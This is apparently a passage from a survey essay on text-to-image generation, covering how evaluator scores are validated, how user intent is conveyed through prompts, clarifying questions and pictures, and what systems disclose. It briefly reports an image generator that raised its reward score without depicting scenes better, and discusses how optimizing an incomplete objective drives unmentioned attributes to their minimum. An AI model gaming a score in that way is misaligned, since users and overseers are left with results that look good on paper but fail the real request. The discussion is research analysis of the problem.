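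The practice view implies that a score can be called valid only for a specified task. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), for example, sets 1,000 drawing problems in the style of school and university exams, such as drawing a molecule or a musical score. Each problem comes with a correct drawing and an average of 6.9 marking questions, such as whether the molecule has exactly 8 carbon atoms. GPT-5 answers these questions with the correct drawing for reference, and also marks spelling, readability and consistency. Under the strict standard, one wrong atom makes the whole image incorrect. Google's Nano Banana Pro met this standard 70.2% of the time and GPT-Image-1.5 met it 42.5% of the time.

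These drawings often need lettering, and an unlabeled diagram could fail even if it depicts its subject well. The white sheet about the boss would likewise deserve full marks if the customer had ordered a sign. A score that gave no credit for writing would therefore be valid for illustrations but not for signs.

### A test with and without the words

Researchers could test fairly easily whether a score responds to depiction or to writing. For each of several hundred prompts, they would prepare four images: the requested scene, the same scene with the prompt written on a poster in the background, a blank sheet, and a sheet with only the prompt written on it. If the score measures depiction, adding the scene should raise it a great deal, while adding the words should hardly change it, with or without the scene. If the sheet with the prompt scores well above the blank one, the score isn't measuring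 depiction alone, no matter how closely it follows human ratings on other images.

In a similar set, one image might show a dog in the room, a second a photograph of a dog, and a third neither. Other sets could show the same scene in different styles, or use images from generators newer than the judge. People who hadn't read the prompts would describe every image, and a separate group would decide whether each description matched its prompt. Those decisions would be the standard, so no model would be used to evaluate itself.

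The last step would be to repeat the 2023 experiment with current models by training a generator to raise the score and then showing people its images from before and after training. If people see the requested scenes more often after training, by about as much as the score suggests, vision-language models can stand in for viewers on prompts of that kind. If the score rises and people see no difference, the generator has learned to raise the score without depicting the scenes any better, as the 2023 generator did with "sixx ttutttas".

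## How a user's intent can be conveyed beyond the words of the prompt

When a game designer types "boss" and means a horned monster, even a judge that interprets every image correctly can't determine that from the word alone. The designer has to convey it in some other way. Many other details never occur to the designer but still have to be decided. A system can decide them without consulting the user, or it can involve the user by asking questions, offering alternatives, or accepting pictures and corrections.

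### Said, meant and preferred

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people want, offers a useful distinction here. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that a system could follow a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behavior reveals, or the preferences they would have if they were rational and well informed. (It could also serve their interests or values, but these seldom depend on how a boss looks.) The designer's prompt, "A boss reads a letter at a desk", could lead to a different picture in each case:

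| What the system follows | What it might draw |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A woman in a gray suit, since the words are true of her |
| Expressed intentions | A horned giant with reading glasses |
| Revealed preferences | A horned giant in purple armor, because the designer kept the last ten purple images |
| Informed preferences | A horned giant with an enormous letter, because the game will show the picture at the size of a stamp |

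Gabriel objects that following instructions can produce results that are far too literal. Following intentions avoids this, but a system may need to know a lot about people's culture and institutions to work out what they mean. Behavior is easier to observe, but many different preferences could explain the same choices. The designer may have kept the purple images for their poses rather than their color. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that preferences can also be underspecified, so observation won't reveal a favorite color if the designer doesn't have one. To follow informed preferences, a system has to correct the preferences it observes, which means going beyond the evidence of what people choose.

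*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence of people's values and reasons, rather than as what a system should ultimately serve. It distinguishes preferring something as a good example of its kind from preferring it all things considered. The designer may think purple giants make the best monsters but still want a drab monster here, because this boss is a tired bureaucrat.

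A reasonable policy is to let intentions determine what the prompt requires and excludes, and to use preferences only for the details it leaves open. If the designer writes "a boss in gray armor", a history of choosing purple shouldn't make the armor purple.

### Open details under optimization

When a prompt leaves a detail open, any value satisfies the prompt, but leaving the choice to the system can be risky. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This is a problem if people care about one of those variables but forgot to mention it.

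*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. A person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The person tells a robot about only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*, and the robot keeps improving those.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total benefit is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system only about revenue and engagement. With some invented values, and zero as the lowest possible value, the site could develop like this:

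| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Stated objective | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The stated objective rises throughout, while the total benefit rises and then falls below its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the process would not yet have converged.

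A second theorem shows that the damage has no limit if, roughly, keeping the total benefit above any given level confines every attribute to a bounded range, and the unmentioned attributes can fall far enough. But in theory, the person can still benefit by regularly updating the stated objective as the situation changes.

The model covers attributes that people always want more of and that trade off against one another. Faithfulness to the prompt can be one of these attributes, unlike the color of a boss's suit. When Ban and colleagues trained a generator only to raise a score based on people's preferences, for example, its images met fewer of their prompts' requirements.

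A generator that only samples from what it has learned is not pushed to extremes in this way. It draws wooden tables and round cookies because they were common in its training pictures. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply to Russell on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly argues that extreme side effects are less likely when a system only has to reach an ordinary value.

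Even an ordinary target can cause trouble, however. Suppose a system should make 15 widgets and its reward is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number it makes. Its expected reward is then:

E[−(*v* − 15)²] = −Var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)²

The system therefore gains both by getting the average right and by making the variance unusually small. For the same reason, a generator trained on a score that peaks for bosses aged 50 would do best if it never drew one aged 35 or 65. Each image would look normal on its own, but the set would have extremely little variety.

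### Sunset light that nobody requested

Training that doesn't maximize a score can also push a detail the prompt leaves open to an extreme. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, from November 2026, examines generators that learn from their own mistakes. When an image fails, a vision-language model called the critic writes a more explicit prompt. The generator then learns to respond to the user's original prompt as it would to the critic's version.

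In one example, the prompt was "four brown monkeys" and the image showed three. The critic's revision kept the count of four but added a mossy log for the monkeys to sit on and golden sunset light. The default critic turned prompts of about 10 words into descriptions of 22 to 25 words, and added an unrequested setting or lighting in 59% to 74% of its revisions.

To test whether these additions become habits, the researchers told the critic to include sunset light in every revision. The share of test images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that showed a sunset rose from 2.2% before training to 82.1% after. Training with critics that favored cold light or a vintage film look also transferred those styles. The study's main score for prompt matching doesn't penalize unrequested lighting, so it couldn't detect the habit directly.

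A slight tendency in the critic can become much stronger in the trained generator. In one run, the critic had no instruction about sunsets and mentioned warm light in only 4.5% of its revisions, but 25.9% of the trained generator's images showed a sunset.

The proposed remedy, Hindsight Twins, trains the generator only on the correction. The critic describes the scene but leaves a blank for the number of monkeys. The software fills the blank once with "four" and once with "three", and uses the difference between the generator's two responses. The log and the sunset are in both versions, so their effects largely cancel out. With the sunset-favoring critic, only 2.4% of the images showed a sunset after this change, and the score for matching the prompts rose from 19.6 to 30.2 out of 100.

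Even this method changed some details the prompt left open. With the default critic, the share of images with plain backgrounds rose from 62.2% to 76.2%, perhaps because plain scenes make requirements such as the number of monkeys easier to meet.

These habits show that ordinary sampling is only as neutral as the model's training. A user who types "four brown monkeys" can't tell whether the sunset appears because it was common in photographs of monkeys or because the model learned it from a critic's prompts. Since the habits came from imitating those prompts, they don't confirm Russell's prediction about systems that maximize an objective.

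### Rewriting the prompt without asking

Silent prompt rewriting takes none of the user's time and works well when the answer is already implicit in the prompt. For example, a language model can calculate which dice add up to 131 and describe them to the image model, but it can't determine which of several acceptable breakfasts the user has in mind.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, measured how many details missing from a request a language model can guess. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details in each, and gave the rest to Qwen3-8B as a user's request. When the model had to write a full description without asking questions, it recovered 14.8% of the hidden details. A larger model might guess better, but many of these details, such as what is standing to the left of a particular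 car, don't follow from the rest of the scene.

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic prompt rewriting with a method that also asks the user questions. On 29 professional design tasks, the average similarity between generated images and reference images was 0.471 with the original prompts, 0.513 with rewritten ones, and 0.613 when a simulated user also answered questions. The margins of error overlap, but we would expect this pattern if rewriting mostly adds detail to a prompt but no new information about the user.

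Rewriting a prompt can also do harm, since a rewriter that keeps mentioning an unwanted object makes the object more likely to appear. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generation Navigator* that rewriting happens before the image exists, so it can't respond to what went wrong.

### Which question to ask

Asking brings in new information, but it takes time, and most questions aren't worth it. M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the improvement it is expected to bring:

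*V*(*a* | *h*) = Eₒ[max E[*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*]] − max E[*U*(*y*) | *h*]

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is the question, *o* is the answer, and *U*(*y*) is how good result *y* is for the user. Each maximum is over the results the system could produce. The formula compares the best expected result after the answer with the best expected result now.

Suppose 90% of the people who type "a boss" mean someone in charge and 10% mean a monster in a game. The right kind of boss is worth 1 and the wrong kind 0. Suppose also that the user wants the suit to be one of four colors, all equally likely, and that the wrong color lowers the value by only 0.02. Treating the two questions separately gives:

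| Question | Expected value without asking | Expected value after asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person in charge or a game monster? | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| What color is the suit? | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.015 |

The system is much less certain about the color (2 bits of entropy) than about the kind of boss (0.47 bits). But the question about the boss is more valuable because getting the boss wrong ruins the picture. If the user's effort in answering any question counts as 0.05 against its value, only the question about the boss is worth asking.

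Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, designed agents that record this kind of uncertainty. For each prompt, a language model builds a "belief graph" of the things the image might contain, their properties and their relations. Each entry has a probability and an importance score. One graph, for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, gave a 9% chance that the breakfast was American and a 35% chance that there was a fork, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. Users can correct the graph directly.

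The study compared three agents. The first multiplied each graph entry's importance by its entropy and asked about the entry with the highest result. The second gave the whole graph to a language model, which chose the question. The third chose questions using only the conversation and written principles, such as avoiding repetition and asking what is easy to answer. Simulated users answered 15 questions about a target image.

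On 30 artistic scenes, images made from the original prompts had an average VQAScore of 0.353. The average was 0.685 for the agent that multiplied, 0.855 for the one that used the graph, and 0.955 for the one that ignored it. Gemini 1.5 models ran the agents, wrote the target descriptions and computed the scores, which may have inflated all three agents' results. Human raters who ranked the images also favored the agent that ignored the graph on these scenes, but on two other collections they most often chose images from the agent that used it as the closest in content.

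Hahn and colleagues found that the agent reading the graph relied too heavily on its importance scores, which were sometimes wrong. So an explicit record of uncertainty doesn't necessarily lead to better questions. It may still help users see what the system is assuming. In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 88% thought a graph of this kind could help them, though they were judging a proposal and hadn't used it in their work.

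### Learning to ask

M R and colleagues trained their model to ask better questions by rewarding it for each hidden detail that appeared in its final description. With one question per hidden detail and a patient simulated user, the model recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. Without questions, it did no better than before training (13.6%), so the improvement came from asking questions rather than from better guessing.

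They then tested the questions on 76 people in a preregistered study. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered questions for as long as they liked. The averages per round were:

| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in image similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

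People answered fewer questions and finished sooner with the trained model, but its questions were longer and drew longer answers. The final images were closer to the photographs, though by very little on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The study doesn't show that people would notice the difference. Participants' first prompts were long, with a median of 74 words, so they may have left out less than a typical request does.

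The study also compared two versions of the same questioner, so it doesn't show whether answering three questions is better than spending the same seven minutes revising one's own prompt.

### Choosing from pictures

Users can recognize some preferences more easily than they can describe them, so Wen and colleagues' system pairs its questions with pictures to choose from. For the request "an app icon for hiking", it might show a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail as options for the main element. It generates all the options from the same random starting noise and changes only the relevant part of the prompt. Each choice adds a line to a list of requirements, which the user can edit.

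The researchers tested this on 128 people who had their own ideas for a logo, a room or some other design. Half of them used the system, and the other half wrote and revised prompts themselves. Both groups had up to 15 minutes. People who used the system rated the match between their ideas and the results at 21.84 out of 28 on average, compared with 18.23 for those who wrote prompts. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups. However, users called only about 53% of the questions useful, and some wanted to skip questions or go back.

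The labels on the pictures make the choices easier to interpret. Someone who picks one of four unlabeled icons may like the mountain, the blue sky or the absence of people. This is Gabriel's problem that many preferences can explain one choice. M R and colleagues' system, APPO, has this problem because it infers how to change a prompt from the images a user selects. It assumes that the prompt already names the essential things, since finding a missing main object through image selections would take too long.

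Labels don't remove the problem completely. Changing "mountain" to "boots" may also change the light, and a user may choose the picture with the better light. The options also limit what users can express. Users picked one of the offered answers 645 times and wrote their own only 31 times. Wen and colleagues suggest that the offered answers usually covered what people wanted, but that typing an answer may also have been too much trouble.

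A varied set of images also shows the user which details the prompt left open, without the system having to ask questions. But the user then has to notice how the images differ and say which difference matters.

### Sending a picture

Renaissance clients attached drawings to their contracts because the figures they wanted were hard to describe. A modern user can upload a reference image for the same reason. The participants in M R and colleagues' study had to describe a photograph in words while looking at it, though outside a study they could have sent the photograph itself.

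A prompt usually specifies too little, but a reference image has the opposite problem of including more than the user wants reproduced. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an aunt at her kitchen table and types "a boss like this". The user might want her face, her posture, the morning light or the grainy film. Greenberg's distinction between what a picture shows and what someone uses it to convey applies here. The photograph shows all of these features, and the system needs some indication of which ones the user means.

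On the truth view, the prompt "a boss" permits a huge set of scenes, while a request for an exact copy of the reference image permits hardly any. The user wants something in between, and a few added words, such as "use only the light", can convey most of what they want. Without those words, the system has to rely on custom. An illustrator who receives a photograph labeled "for the pose" knows to ignore the wallpaper, but there may be no settled custom for a photograph with no label.

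### Leaving the rest unchanged

An instruction to edit an image, unlike a prompt for a new image, requires the model to keep nearly everything the user doesn't mention. If the user asks only for a larger desk, the gray suit in the image has to stay.

This resembles Lewis's first proposal about fiction, with the previous image in place of the real world. The new scene should be as much like the old one as the instruction allows, but that can still require changing most of the pixels. A user who types "make it night" wants the same room, but nearly every pixel should become darker, the window should stop lighting the desk, and a lamp may need to be on. If the user asks for a larger desk, it may have to hide part of the rug.

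The rule covers details that the user never noticed, such as a small scar on the boss's chin. Keeping such details unchanged is a sensible default even when the user didn't intend them, because an editor that changes them freely forces the user to inspect the whole picture after each correction.

Liu and colleagues studied when a system should edit an image and when it should start again. At each step of a pilot test, they tried both and scored the results with the benchmark's evaluator. Starting again scored higher 47.0% of the time, editing scored higher 39.4% of the time, and the rest were ties. They then trained a model to choose between editing, starting again and stopping. Stopping matters because another attempt can make a good image worse. For the same reason, the system delivers its highest-scoring image, even if that isn't the last one.

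Those scores reflect how well each image meets the original prompt, not whether the boss kept her face and gray suit. A user who has grown attached to the face may prefer a flawed edit to a new image with a higher score. Some of the people who wrote their own prompts in Wen and colleagues' study complained that elements changed from one version to the next.

### Users who don't know yet

Users often don't have much of an intention to convey, though all these methods seem to assume that they do. Gabriel mentions the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to plans, which are usually partial and filled in later. One of Wen and colleagues' participants started with a 21-word request for a bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six rounds, the prompt had grown to 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and lights under the furniture. Another participant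 said the questions had helped to "tease out details I had not thought of".

The participant may have come to want pop art only while comparing pictures, or may have picked it as the least bad option, so the choice doesn't show that the system discovered a hidden wish. But the participant wanted the fireplace and the bed from the beginning, so there was an intent to convey, and a system that dropped the fireplace in favor of more pop art would have failed.

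When a system silently rewrites a prompt to add details the user has no view about, it doesn't override anything, but the user loses the chance to form a view unless they see what was added. If the system asks instead, someone who has never thought about the boss's carpet may invent an answer to be helpful, and the system will then treat it as a requirement. Users should always be able to answer "I don't mind", and that answer should leave the detail open.

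Pictures influence people more strongly than words do. A user who sees four minimalist beds will probably choose a minimalist bed, and one who uploads a reference image may come to like the wallpaper in it. Editing works best for users who haven't decided what they want, because they can react to a scene without having planned it. It also fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that people do better when they can revise their objective along the way. But the first image then matters a great deal, because someone who starts with monkeys at sunset may never consider setting the scene at noon.

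### Telling conveyed intent from acquired taste

If seeing images changes what people want, their satisfaction with the final image is weak evidence that the system correctly inferred what they wanted. Wen and colleagues' ratings would rise if the images came closer to what people originally wanted, but also if people came to want what they were shown. M R and colleagues avoid this problem by giving everyone a fixed target, which leaves out users who are still deciding what they want.

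To separate the two effects, researchers could ask people who need a picture to list, before seeing any images, what must appear, what must not, and what they don't mind. The researchers would then randomly assign each person one of the methods, with the same generator and time limit for everyone. One group would only revise their own prompts. Other people would check the final images against the lists to measure how well each method conveyed users' original intentions.

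To test intentions formed along the way, an experiment would give some participants an image based on another person's answers to the same questions, without telling them. If they were as pleased as participants whose own answers were used, taking part would explain their satisfaction better than anything they had conveyed. If they were much less pleased, their own answers must have contained information that mattered to them. Asking again a week later would show whether the new preferences lasted.

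### What a system should disclose

An image has too many details for a system to report everything it added, so it should report the choices that a user might want to reverse but could easily miss. These include the meaning it gave to an ambiguous word, anything it took from the user's past choices, and whatever a rewriter added to the prompt. OpenAI lets developers read the rewritten prompt, but someone using a developer's app may never see it.

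Wen and colleagues' list of requirements would be more useful if each line also showed its origin, such as "you wrote this", "you chose this" or "added automatically". The user could then delete the system's additions without rereading a 160-word prompt.

Hahn and colleagues' graph would be less reliable for this purpose than it looks, because its probabilities describe the detailed prompts the agent might write, not what the image model tends to draw. For example, the graph could put the chance of a fork at 35% while the image model adds a fork to almost every picture of breakfast.

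The sunset habit is even harder to disclose, because after training it is part of the generator and doesn't appear in any rewritten prompt. A user who compared their prompt with the text sent to the image model would find "four brown monkeys" in both. Only someone who generated many images and counted the sunsets would discover the habit. Developers are in the best position to do this, and could publish the results for common kinds of prompt, so that people who want monkeys at noon know they have to specify the time of day.
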